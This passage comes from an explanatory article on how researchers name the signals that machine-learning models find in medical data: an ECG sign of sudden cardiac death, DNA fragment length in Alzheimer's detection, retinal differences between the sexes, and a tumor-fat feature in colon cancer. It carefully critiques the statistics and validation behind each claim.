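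Without a name for the signal, it's hard to rule out less interesting explanations. For example, a knee X-ray shows some of the soft tissue around the joint, so a network could in principle estimate the patient's weight, and heavier people may have more knee pain. A surgeon also can't repair a defect that nobody can point to, although a doctor could still use the network's score as a reason to take a patient's pain seriously.

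### Naming a sign of sudden cardiac death

Work on sudden cardiac death had a similar problem until recently. The data come from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG has 12 traces, called leads, each showing this activity from a different direction. Lead aVL shows it from the left shoulder. In each trace, the main spike of a heartbeat can have a small dip (Q wave), a tall peak (R wave) and a second dip (S wave).

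Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues published their study in *Nature* in June 2026. According to Scientific American, they trained a standard network on more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 patients in Sweden, with labels from death certificates. The network flagged about 2.2% of patients as high risk. The annual rate of sudden cardiac death was 7% among these patients, compared with 4.6% among those flagged by the usual ultrasound test. The signal also predicted risk in data from the United States and Taiwan.

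These results show that the ECG contains a signal, but not what it looks like. According to the announcement of an earlier talk by Obermeyer (Stanford APARC's *(Machine) Learning About Sudden Cardiac Death*), the team wanted to connect the network's predictions with how electricity moves through the heart. They built a generative model of the ECG and morphed the traces towards higher risk, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan had morphed faces. The most visible change appeared in lead aVL.

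People have described this change in different ways. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the referees' reports and the team's replies, one referee calls it a missing S wave. Patient Care Online (2026), a news site for doctors, describes it as slurring at the end of the R wave, along with a shift in the heart's electrical axis. The two descriptions may refer to the same traces, because an R wave that tails off slowly can hide the S wave, the dip that normally follows it. But the S wave can also be missing without any slurring, if the R wave drops sharply back to the baseline and stays there. Searching for one sign would therefore not select exactly the same patients as searching for the other.

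The team could avoid part of this problem because an ECG is a series of numbers. They measured the new shape with first and second differences. A first difference is the change from one point of the trace to the next, and a second difference is the change from one first difference to the next. If three neighbouring values are 5, 3 and 2, the first differences are −2 and −1 and the second difference is +1. A computer can calculate these for any patient without anyone deciding what counts as a slur. Doctors would still need a description in words to spot the sign by eye.

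The referees also asked whether the sign was new. The second referee noted that a missing S wave in aVL goes with left axis deviation, a sign cardiologists already know, which can indicate a block in one branch of the heart's electrical conduction system. The team compared the two in the same statistical model, and according to Obermeyer's letter to the editor, the new sign added independent information, about as much as left axis deviation did. This is more useful than a simple yes because a cardiologist then knows what to expect from checking for both.

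The first referee was surprised that a single lead mattered so much, and asked how well the other leads predicted death. The team found predictive power spread broadly across the leads, even though the sign that people can see was concentrated in aVL. Obermeyer suggests that the underlying process affects the whole heart muscle. That is possible, but some overlap is inevitable because an ECG machine calculates aVL and five other leads from the same three limb electrodes. A change in aVL therefore has to show up in at least some of the others. In any case, people named the sign where they could see it, and the network may be using much more than that sign.

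The model's success in other countries doesn't establish that the named sign also predicts death. Someone would have to measure the shape in aVL in new patients and compare death rates between those who have it and those who don't. The team did plan a strict test of their main results. When they revised the paper, they had used only 60% of the Swedish data, and they intended to retrain the network on that part, freeze it and repeat the main analyses on the remaining 40%. The explanation for the sign is less settled. The first referee called the team's idea about scarring and faulty conduction in the heart muscle biologically plausible, but asked them to label it as speculation. Patient Care Online advises doctors not to change their practice yet.

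### Names written by software

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to automate the naming. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that a language model that can process images, such as GPT-4, could describe the differences between morphed faces. But agreement among 54 people is meaningful because they are different people, and a single model that gives the same answer 54 times may just be repeating one bias. Its training data also includes existing textbooks, so its answers may favor familiar signs even more strongly than an expert panel's would.

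A different approach uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero for any given input. Ideally, each entry responds to one recognisable thing. Software collects the examples that give an entry its highest values, and a language model writes a sentence about what they have in common. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes how social scientists have started using this method to generate hypotheses, and cites HypotheSAEs, a version developed by Movva and colleagues.

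*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of such sentences from a comparison of chatbots' answers. Some are precise, like the one that says the answer contains corrupted characters, which anyone can check. But another says the answer has punctuation, such as periods, commas or brackets, at the end of a sentence, phrase or piece of code. Almost any paragraph fits that description, so researchers could easily "confirm" it without learning anything.

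Proposing many names also produces false positives. If software proposes 1,000 names unrelated to the outcome, about 50 will still pass a test with the usual 5% threshold. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* recommends that researchers who generate many hypotheses also use methods for testing many hypotheses. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown things, but it also cites reports of negative results when researchers used them for other tasks.

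In a recent example from medicine, researchers studied a model's internals to name the main signal it uses to detect Alzheimer's disease. The model, Pleiades, comes from the company Prima Mente and analyses free-floating DNA fragments in the blood. GEN, a biotechnology news site, reports that it has 7 billion parameters. The company Goodfire examined how Pleiades detects Alzheimer's and concluded that it relies mainly on fragment length. A much simpler model that Goodfire then trained on fragment length alone reached an AUC of 0.78.

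Fragment length is an unusually good name for a signal because a laboratory can measure it in agreed units, without Pleiades and without any argument about what a picture shows. The simple model tests the claim about the population, that fragment lengths differ between people with and without Alzheimer's. It is weaker evidence about Pleiades, which could reach its predictions in another way. GEN reports that the types of cell that released the DNA, including neurons and immune cells, also predicted the disease. If different types of cell release fragments of different lengths, "fragment length" and "cell type" could partly describe the same signal.

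Goodfire reports on its *Life Sciences* page that the simple model also worked in an independent group of patients. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account, and Goodfire called the work on robustness a pilot study. Fragment length can also depend on how a clinic handles the blood. If a tube stands too long before processing, white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA. Researchers could measure this effect by splitting each patient's sample in two and processing one half immediately and the other several hours later.

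## What was found when the retinal signs of sex were tested?

Predicting sex from retinal photographs is one of the few cases in which researchers have turned an unexplained prediction into named signs, measured those signs in new patients and taught people to look for them. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) did this at the University of British Columbia and reported it in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a classifier, studied visualisations of what it responded to, wrote 14 hypotheses, tested these on 100 new photographs and retested the successful ones on 400 more.

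### From a classifier to 14 hypotheses

The team started with 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, of which 3,146 came from a public collection called ODIR and 1,600 from a hospital in Vancouver. An ophthalmologist had excluded eyes with signs of disease so that the classifier couldn't rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. The team trained VGG16, a fairly simple convolutional network, to predict sex from 3,306 of the images. The network reached an AUC of 0.66 on test images from ODIR and 0.73 on test images from the hospital. A second network, trained on randomly shuffled labels, did no better than chance.

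Poplin and colleagues' model had reached an AUC of 0.97, but with far more training images. A classifier trained on as few images as this one may learn only the easiest signs, so explaining it may not explain Poplin's model. The team chose VGG16, a simple network, because its visualisations are easier to interpret. Their earlier preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, reported AUCs of 0.68 and 0.79 from a larger network but took the visualisations from VGG16. The published paper uses VGG16 for both the AUCs and the visualisations.

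The attribution maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. They highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, which added little to what Poplin and colleagues' maps had suggested. The more specific ideas came from activation maximisation, which starts with a photograph and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the network's output for "male" or "female", with some blurring to keep the changes smooth. This is similar to making a counterfactual image, but without a generator to keep the result realistic.

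The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures that resembled vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges and more contrast. The preprint also describes a dark ring around the disc in these versions. The disc faded in the "female" versions. The team drew two general ideas from these pictures, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc, and turned them into 14 differences that software could measure.

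Four of the hypotheses were about the disc, which was expected to be larger, brighter and sharper-edged in men, with a darker area around it. Six were that vessels cover more of the retina in men, either in the whole photograph, one of its four quadrants or the macula. Three were that men's vessels have more branches, more nodes (the points where branches meet or end) and a greater total length. The last was that the foveal avascular zone, a small area without vessels at the centre of the macula, is larger in women.

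Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that this step was subjective, but argue that all natural science begins with subjective observations. That is a fair defence, since they tested the hypotheses on other photographs. But it is still unclear how much the classifier contributed, because an ophthalmologist would probably have thought of the vessels and the disc without it.

The network trained on shuffled labels could have helped to settle this, but the team used it only to check accuracy and did not ask observers to compare its visualisations with those of the real classifier. If thick vessels had appeared in the "male" versions from both networks, the idea probably wouldn't have come from anything the classifier had learned about sex.

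### Nine signs in 100 photographs, five in 400

To test the hypotheses, the team marked the disc and the fovea under an ophthalmologist's supervision and used another neural network to trace the vessels. A program then turned the tracing into a graph of nodes and branches. The team also measured the brightness of a ring around the disc, from the disc's edge to 1.4 times the disc's radius, after adjusting for the photograph's average brightness.

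The researchers compared men and women using the effect size d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people of the same sex differ from one another. For example, in the 100 photographs used for exploration, men had 379 vessel branches on average and women 329, with a standard deviation of about 47. The difference of 50 branches gives d = 1.07.

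The table lists the nine hypotheses that the team retested. A minus sign means that the difference went against the hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 photographs | Adjusted P in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| More nodes in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
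| More vessel coverage in men, upper temporal quadrant | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| More vessel coverage in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |
| Larger foveal avascular zone in women | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.416 |
| More vessel coverage in men, lower temporal quadrant | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.404 |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |

The tests supported five hypotheses. Men had more branches, more nodes, greater total vessel length, more vessel coverage in the upper temporal quadrant (the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side) and a darker ring around the disc. The differences are small. In the 400 photographs, men had 351 branches on average and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60, so the count is a poor guide to any one person's sex.

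The results also don't support the general idea that men's vessels are more prominent. Vessels covered the same share of the whole photograph in both sexes, and the lower temporal quadrant showed no difference. The measurements that held up mostly concern how much the vessels branch, whereas the visualisations had suggested thick vessels.

The paper is inconsistent about which hypotheses passed the exploration stage. Its text lists nine, including vessel coverage of the macula but not of the whole photograph. Its results table shows ten with P below 0.05, including both. The team then retested vessel coverage of the whole photograph in the larger set, but not coverage of the macula, which had a d of 0.39 in the exploration set.

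### Why did the differences shrink?

All nine differences were smaller in the larger set, and two reversed direction. Some shrinkage, sometimes called the winner's curse, is expected when researchers select results from a small sample. With 50 photographs of each sex, a feature needed a d of at least 0.33 to pass. A feature with a true d of 0.27 would pass less than 40% of the time, and only when chance exaggerated the difference. Its measured d would then average 0.47.

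This is why a second set of photographs was necessary. If the team had stopped after the exploration stage, they would have reported a large sex difference in the foveal avascular zone that disappeared in new patients. They would also have overestimated the difference in branches fourfold.

But selection can't easily explain a fall from 1.07 to 0.27. The gap is about three times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it, even allowing for this being the largest of several results. The two sets may have differed in some other way. According to the preprint, the women in the exploration set were on average three years older than the men (45 against 42), while the ages in the larger set were almost equal. If fewer vessels are visible in older eyes, the age difference could explain some of the drop, but probably not much.

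A small exploration set also misses real signs. Vessel coverage in the upper nasal quadrant, on the side of the nose, had a d of 0.28, which is as large as the best results in the final test but wasn't enough to pass with 100 photographs. Delavari and colleagues made the exploration set small on purpose, so that only the largest effects would pass. This saved photographs for the final test, but it also means the list of five can't be complete.

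The photographs in both test sets also came from much younger people than those used to train the classifier. The preprint gives an average age of 43 for the two test sets, compared with 57 for ODIR and 82 for the Vancouver training photographs. It is encouraging that the five differences appeared in younger people, but a sign that appears only in old age could have helped the classifier and still failed the test.

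### How strong is the evidence for the five?

Because testing many hypotheses produces false positives, Delavari and colleagues adjusted the P-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It sorts the P-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank:

adjusted P = P × (number of tests) / rank

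If a later result in the list has a smaller adjusted value, the earlier one takes that value too. The number of nodes had the smallest P-value. With 200 photographs of each sex, a d of 0.299 gives a P of about 0.0015 in a one-sided test. Multiplying this by 9 and dividing by its rank of 1 gives 0.0135, almost the same as the paper's 0.0136.

The other printed values also match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in one direction as evidence. This is legitimate here because each hypothesis predicted a direction, and the differences for all five successful hypotheses were in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, the default at many journals, would double the P-values. Those for the branches, the nodes and the ring would stay below 0.05, at 0.031, 0.027 and 0.047. Those for total length and coverage of the upper temporal quadrant would rise to 0.09 and 0.10.

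A more serious problem is that the 400 photographs came from only 297 patients, according to the preprint. If no patient contributed more than two, both eyes of 103 patients were included. The paper describes ordinary t-tests, which treat each photograph as coming from a different person. But a person's two eyes tend to be alike, so the second eye adds less information than a new patient would.

The size of this effect depends on how similar a person's two eyes are. If their measurements had a correlation of 0.5, the 400 photographs would carry about as much information as 318 independent ones. The one-sided adjusted P-values for total length and upper temporal coverage would rise to between 0.07 and 0.08, and the other three would stay just below 0.05. If the tests were also two-sided, none of the five would be below 0.05. The differences may still be real, but the evidence for them is weaker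 than the published P-values suggest. Choosing one eye per patient at random, or using a statistical model that allows for paired eyes, would fix the problem.

The five findings also overlap. Each new branch in a graph usually adds a node, so the branch and node counts are almost the same measurement (351 branches and 349 nodes in men). Total length increases with them, and the coverage of the upper temporal quadrant comes from the same vessel tracing. The findings are more accurately described as one difference in how the vessels branch, a weaker one in a single quadrant, and one in the brightness around the disc.

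Delavari and colleagues also checked whether harmless irregularities near the disc, such as a tilted disc or a crescent of pigment at its edge, could explain the sex difference in the ring. They report in their preprint that when they excluded photographs with such irregularities, d fell from 0.24 to 0.20 and P was 0.053. Some of the change in P comes from having fewer photographs. But the sex difference was much larger in the 36 photographs with a pigmented crescent (d = 0.91), so crescents may contribute to the overall result.

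Eye size could partly explain the difference in the number of branches. Men tend to have longer eyes, and a camera with a fixed angle of view captures a larger area of retina in a longer eye, so the photograph could show more branches even if the vessels were no denser. The team scaled measurements by the distance between the disc and the fovea where they considered it appropriate, but the formulas in the paper don't apply this to the branch count. Counting branches within a circle whose radius is a fixed multiple of that distance would be a simple check.

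### How much of the prediction do the signs explain?

An effect size can be converted into an AUC. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in men and women, the chance that a randomly chosen man has a higher value than a randomly chosen woman is

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For the number of nodes, the best of the five, this is Φ(0.299 / 1.414), or about 0.58.

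If the five features were independent, their combined effect size would be the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes. This gives d = 0.55 and an AUC of 0.65. The vessel features overlap, so a fairer estimate uses only the nodes, the upper temporal quadrant and the ring, which gives an AUC of 0.62.

This isn't far below the 0.66 that the team's classifier reached on ODIR, although the patients were different, but it is very far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' model. Under the same assumptions, matching that model would take about 80 independent features, each as predictive as the number of nodes. More likely, the model used a few stronger signs that nobody has identified, or combinations of signs that researchers miss when they compare one average at a time.

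The tests on the 400 photographs also give no direct evidence of what the classifier uses, because they checked only whether the differences exist in the population. Delavari and colleagues argue in the preprint that, because the hypotheses came only from the network, the verified differences are the ones it uses, but this doesn't follow. A person could notice vessels in a visualisation, count their branches and find a real sex difference, even if the network relied on the colour of the vessels.

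The team could have tested the claim about the model by darkening the ring in real photographs and checking whether the classifier's score moved towards "male". They could also have run the classifier on the 400 photographs and analysed men and women separately. If women with more branches got more "male" scores than other women, that would be some evidence that the classifier uses branching or something correlated with it.

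### Teaching people to see the signs

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to use the new signs. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs. In each trial, participants saw a man's and a woman's retina side by side and tried to pick the man's. Over 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists were correct 51.6% of the time and the laypeople 52.0%. Neither group did reliably better than guessing. These results also provide the measurement of human performance that was missing from Poplin and colleagues' work.

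Training took about 15 minutes. Participants saw a short illustrated presentation on the signs and then practised on 50 pairs, learning the right answer after each. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the laypeople 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. The paper compares this to earlier research on sexing day-old chicks, in which novices performed as well as professionals once somebody had pointed out what to look for.

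A score on pairs can be compared directly with an AUC, so people's score after 15 minutes corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, close to the classifier's own results. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, Ipek Oruç, who led the research, sees the gap between this score and 100% as a sign that more differences remain undiscovered. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since people may also miss signs they know about. The AUC of 0.97 from a photograph is better evidence that undiscovered differences remain.

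It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the named signs. Everyone received both the presentation and the 50 practice pairs, so feedback alone might have taught people something, as it did in Ludwig and Mullainathan's experiment with morphed faces. Participants in the retinal study may have noticed a difference in colour or sharpness that wasn't in the presentation. The signs, as measured by software, would give an AUC of about 0.62 to 0.65. They could therefore account for most of the final score, but only if people judged them by eye nearly as well as the software did.

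Both groups also did better during practice (74.3% for the ophthalmologists and 80.2% for the laypeople) than afterwards. Perhaps the practice pairs were easier, or people stopped applying what they had learned once the feedback ended. Delavari and colleagues suggest that the benefits of learning may not have lasted into the final block.

Two more groups would make this a much better test of the signs. One would practise with feedback but without the presentation. The other would see a presentation on signs that had failed, such as the size of the foveal avascular zone, and then practise on the same pairs. If both groups improved to 66%, the named signs would have contributed nothing, whereas if both stayed near 50%, the signs would explain most of the improvement.

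An earlier experiment gives some reason to think feedback isn't enough. For *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) made an online quiz with a tutorial on how to tell the sexes apart, mainly by the angles between vessels on the nasal side of the disc. Participants then practised on 50 images with feedback and took a test on 50 more. The 210 people who completed it averaged only 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than others.

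The 66% and 54% scores aren't directly comparable, because the quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, which is still clearly better than 54%, and both groups had the same number of practice trials. Better signs may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different photographs, and an online quiz may attract less attentive participants.

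### Starting from anatomy instead of a model

Dieck and colleagues were responding to an article with the same title as theirs, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2020). Yamashita and colleagues chose 39 measurements that eye researchers already used, rather than looking inside a classifier, and compared them between 76 men and 36 women, all healthy Japanese volunteers with an average age of 26. They used only right eyes, which avoided the problem of paired data.

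The measurements covered the shape of the disc, the paths and angles of the large vessels, and the colour of eight small circles around the disc. For each circle, the team recorded the average intensity of red, green and blue light, and calculated a tessellation index:

TFI = R / (R + G + B)

A high value means the retina looks redder. Yamashita and colleagues relate this to the choroid, a layer of larger blood vessels behind the retina. They say men have a thinner choroid, which makes its vessels easier to see and the photograph redder.

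A statistical model combining seven of the measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779. The team repeatedly fitted the model to 111 people and predicted the sex of the one left out. In the article's abstract, the team mistakenly describes this AUC as an accuracy of 77.9%, and Delavari and colleagues repeat the error. The AUC may be slightly too high if the team used all 112 people to choose the seven measurements, because the person left out would then have influenced the choice.

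Delavari and colleagues criticise the study for testing about 40 measurements without adjusting for multiple comparisons. With 39 tests, the strict Bonferroni correction requires a P-value below 0.0013. Ten of the colour measurements had P-values below 0.001 and would pass, but none of the shape measurements would. For example, the finding that the artery in the upper temporal quadrant ran closer to the macula in women had a P-value of 0.01.

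Further data from 838 men and 815 women, with average ages of 53 and 54, support both kinds of difference. Similar measurements gave an AUC of 0.80, and women again had higher green intensity around the disc and smaller retinal artery angles. That AUC is far better than the 0.62 to 0.65 from Delavari and colleagues' five signs. So far, prior knowledge of anatomy has led to a better explanation in terms of named features than visualisations of a classifier have.

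The two approaches also gave consistent results for the ring around the disc. The Japanese team found higher green intensity there in women, and the Canadian team, Delavari and colleagues, found that women's rings were brighter in greyscale, which gives the most weight to green. The measurements aren't identical, because only the Canadian team adjusted for the brightness of the whole photograph. Even so, the ring is the best supported of the five signs, although it isn't entirely new.

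Lang and Cole-Lewis's results complicate the explanation because the attribute their panel discussed for sex, the visibility of the choroidal vessels, changed in the opposite direction from what earlier research had found. Perhaps their classifier learned something specific to its training photographs, or the style coordinate changed another property, such as colour, along with the vessels. Measuring the vessels in the classifier's training data would help to separate these possibilities. If they were more visible in the sex that the attribute suggests, the disagreement would reflect a difference between populations. Otherwise, the change in the generated images would need another explanation.

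### Other signs and a test with Turner syndrome

Dieck and colleagues began with a classifier that identified sex correctly in 82.9% of photographs from UK Biobank. They moved a grey square across 120 photographs and recorded how the score changed. Covering the area around the disc strongly affected the score in about 80% of them, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. The team then marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but their sizes and positions hardly separated men from women. This fits Delavari and colleagues' finding that the difference in disc size mostly disappeared in the larger set.

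After looking at hundreds of photographs that the classifier had classified with confidence, Dieck and colleagues chose the angles between vessels as a possible sign of sex. Yamashita and colleagues had also found differences in vessel angles, though on the temporal side. The Canadian team didn't measure these angles, so their results neither support nor contradict this sign.

Before training, Dieck and colleagues had processed the photographs, which evened out differences in colour. Their classifier still reached 82.9%, so the reddish colour of men's retinas can't be essential for predicting sex. Other classifiers may still use it. Dieck and colleagues also found that the predictions for raw and processed photographs overlapped little, which suggests to them that colour carries information too.

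The team also tested a biological explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each of their cells switches one off at random. This could create a patchwork of slightly different light-sensitive cells that a classifier might detect. People with Turner syndrome who have only one X chromosome can't have this patchwork, so if the classifier needed it to recognise women, it should have failed on them. Instead, it classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome as female, and the team rejected the hypothesis. Tests that can rule out a suspected cause without anyone seeing the sign are rare.

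*Interpretable gender classification using BagNets* (2021), by Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues, tested a classifier limited to local details. A BagNet processes small patches of the photograph separately and averages their evidence for "male" and "female", so it can't compare distant parts of the retina or measure the distance between the disc and the fovea. It still performed as well as Inception-v3, the type of network that Poplin and colleagues used, so local details must contain most of the information that Inception-v3 could extract.

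A BagNet could still use the number of branches, because it averages over patches. If each patch with a branching vessel counts as slightly male, a retina with more of them gets a more male score. But most of the evidence came from the disc, where patches mainly counted toward "male", and the macula, where they mainly counted toward "female". Differences in branching across the whole retina wouldn't produce this pattern. A darker ring might explain some of the evidence near the disc, but none of the five signs explains the evidence for "female" at the macula.

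The macula is probably the best place to look next. It mattered in Dieck and colleagues' grey-square test, and Korot and colleagues' classifier did worse on eyes with disease at the fovea. Delavari and colleagues say they didn't pursue the macula as a theme because it didn't stand out in their visualisations. They took two measurements there, but the foveal avascular zone showed no difference between the sexes in the larger set, and they didn't retest vessel coverage.

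More recent work hasn't settled the question. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, used classifiers and explanation tools on 2,967 photographs to study whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. They matched the two groups on age, ethnicity and severity of disease, which helps rule out some confounders, but whether the five signs appear in healthy eyes elsewhere is a separate question. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind sex prediction as elusive.

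## Can pathologists use a feature that a survival model found?

A new sign that predicts who will die of colon cancer could affect treatment, unlike the weak retinal signs of sex, which doctors don't need. Researchers used a model's scores to find one such sign, the tumor adipose feature (TAF), which can be seen under an ordinary microscope. It consists of small clusters of moderately to poorly differentiated tumor cells next to fat tissue. Poorly differentiated cells have lost much of the structure of the tissue they came from, and tumors with such cells tend to be more aggressive.

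### A model trained on survival

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) used slides from patients with stage II or stage III cancer at the Medical University of Graz in Austria. In stage II, the tumor has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall but has not reached the lymph nodes. In stage III, it has reached them. Most stage III patients get chemotherapy after surgery. Chemotherapy helps only a small share of stage II patients, so doctors would like to know which of those patients are at high risk.

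The team developed the model on 3,652 cases from 1984 to 2007. One network, trained on pathologists' outlines, located the tumor on each slide. A second network calculated a risk score for the patient from square patches of tissue, about half a millimetre across, taken from the tumor and its edge. Its training labels recorded only how long each patient was followed and whether the patient died of the cancer, not which patches mattered.

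The training maximised a quantity called the Cox partial likelihood. Whenever a patient dies, the formula compares that patient's score, f, with the scores of everyone still under observation at that time:

likelihood for one death = e^f(patient who died) / Σ e^f(everyone still under observation)

Suppose three patients are under observation, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first one dies. The likelihood is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 1), or 0.58. If all three scores had been 0, it would have been 0.33. Training multiplies these values over all deaths and adjusts the network to make the product larger, so the network learns to give higher scores to patients who die sooner.

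The team tested the model on 1,239 held-out cases from the same years and 738 from 2008 to 2013. The model's AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.698 in the first set and 0.686 in the second. Nine standard clinical features, such as age, tumor grade and spread to the lymph nodes, did about as well on their own (0.678 and 0.683). Combining them with the model's score raised the AUC to 0.733 and 0.721, so the score adds predictive information that the standard features lack.

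### Two hundred kinds of tissue

To find out what the scores depended on, Wulczyn and colleagues tried to predict them from other information about the same patients. They measured success by R², the share of variation explained:

R² = 1 − (variation left over after the prediction) / (total variation)

The standard clinical features explained only 18% of the variation in the model's predictions in both test sets (R² = 0.18). The model had learned a little of what doctors already record, mainly how deep the tumor had grown and how many lymph nodes it had reached.

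The team then sorted the patches of tissue by appearance. They used an existing network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike. The network was trained on everyday photographs, without any data on cancer or survival. The team then used a standard procedure called k-means to group 100,000 patches from the training cases into clusters. K-means starts with a set number of centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The team tried between 10 and 500 clusters and chose 200.

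For each held-out patient, software assigned every tumor patch to the nearest cluster and calculated the percentage of patches in each one. A linear regression then predicted the model's score from these percentages:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b₂₀₀p₂₀₀

Here p₁ is the percentage of the patient's patches in cluster 1, and b₁ is how much the predicted score rises when p₁ rises by one percentage point and the other percentages in the equation stay the same. All 200 clusters gave an R² of 0.73 in the first test set and 0.80 in the second. The team picked ten clusters by repeatedly adding the one that improved the prediction most, and these ten gave 0.57 and 0.61.

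In a regression on 738 patients, 200 columns of random numbers would explain about 27% of the variation by chance. The published values are adjusted R², which corrects for this, so overfitting is probably not the main reason they are so high.

A better reason for caution is that the model averages the information it extracts from the patches before calculating the score, so a patient's score is close to the average of the scores it would give each patch separately. If patches in the same cluster tend to get similar scores, the cluster percentages will reproduce the patient's score fairly well, whatever the clusters contain. The high R² therefore shows that similar-looking tissue tends to get similar scores, which is useful to know but does not explain why the scores are high or low.

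Wulczyn and colleagues call all 200 clusters human-interpretable, but pathologists described only ten. The other 190, which nobody has described, explain another 16 to 19 percentage points of the variation in the model's scores. All 200 together leave 20% to 27% of the variation unexplained.

One of the ten is described as out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumor. The model gave these patches an average score of −0.86, almost the lowest of the ten. The low-grade tissue may have lowered the score, or the blur itself may have. Blurring sharp patches of the same kind of tissue and rerunning the model would help separate these two explanations.

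### The cluster with the highest scores

TAF was cluster 72. Its patches had an average score of 2.76, while the next highest of the 200 clusters averaged 0.97. Patches in which pathologists had marked tumor cells inside small vessels, a known warning sign, averaged 1.03.

Since the model can score a patch without the rest of the slide, this is fairly direct evidence that it assigns a high risk to tissue of this kind. It does not show which part of the image raises the score. The model could be responding to the fat, the disordered tumor cells, the lack of scar tissue between them, or only to the combination. Counterfactual tissue images could help to find out.

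TAF appears to capture more than tumor depth. A tumor usually has to grow through the muscle of the bowel wall to reach much fat, and doctors already record this as category T3 or T4. But every stage II tumor in the study was T3 or T4, and many of them contained no TAF. TAF and the model's score also both predicted survival when the team looked only at T3 tumors.

The table compares the model's AUC with the AUC of a single number, the percentage of a patient's tumor patches in the TAF cluster.

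| Patients | Number | Model | TAF alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage II, 1984–2007 | 601 | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Stage II, 2008–2013 | 328 | 0.663 | 0.634 |
| Stage III, 1984–2007 | 638 | 0.655 | 0.629 |
| Stage III, 2008–2013 | 410 | 0.655 | 0.682 |
| Both stages, 1984–2007 | 1,239 | 0.698 | 0.661 |
| Both stages, 2008–2013 | 738 | 0.686 | 0.682 |

With both stages combined, TAF alone kept 81% of the model's advantage over guessing in the first set and 98% in the second. By contrast, the five retinal signs that Delavari and colleagues confirmed predict far less accurately than the best classifier. The gap is smaller for TAF partly because the survival model is much less accurate than the retinal classifier, so a single feature has less accuracy to match.

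The team did this analysis after running the model on the test sets, and they measured TAF's AUC in the same patients they had used to identify it. They chose TAF for its link with the model's scores rather than with deaths, which limits the bias, but it still needed a test on new patients.

The first step was to test whether people could recognise the TAF. Five members of the team, two of them anatomic pathologists, studied 50 example patches and practised on 50 more with feedback. They then judged 200 new patches, half of which the software had assigned to the TAF cluster. The pathologists' answers matched the software's on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the other three members' on 90.0% to 95.5%, so experience gave no obvious advantage, as with the retinal signs.

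These percentages would mean less on a whole slide, where most patches don't show TAF, because false alarms add up when a sign is rare, as with REDMOD's scans. If 1 patch in 100 showed TAF, a reader who was right 90% of the time would wrongly mark 11 patches for every one marked correctly. A pathologist who examines a whole tumor also has to decide how much TAF is enough to matter, which the patch test did not cover.

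### Two pathologists and 258 new cases

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested TAF without the model. They used 258 consecutive cases of stage II and III colon cancer diagnosed at a hospital in Monza, Italy, between 2013 and 2015. Two gastrointestinal pathologists first studied the Austrian example patches and practised on other cases from their own archive. They then separately examined all the glass slides containing tumor under a microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They rated TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several) or widespread.

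The two pathologists chose the same one of the four categories in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread or not, they agreed in 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most cases are not widespread, and the statistic κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

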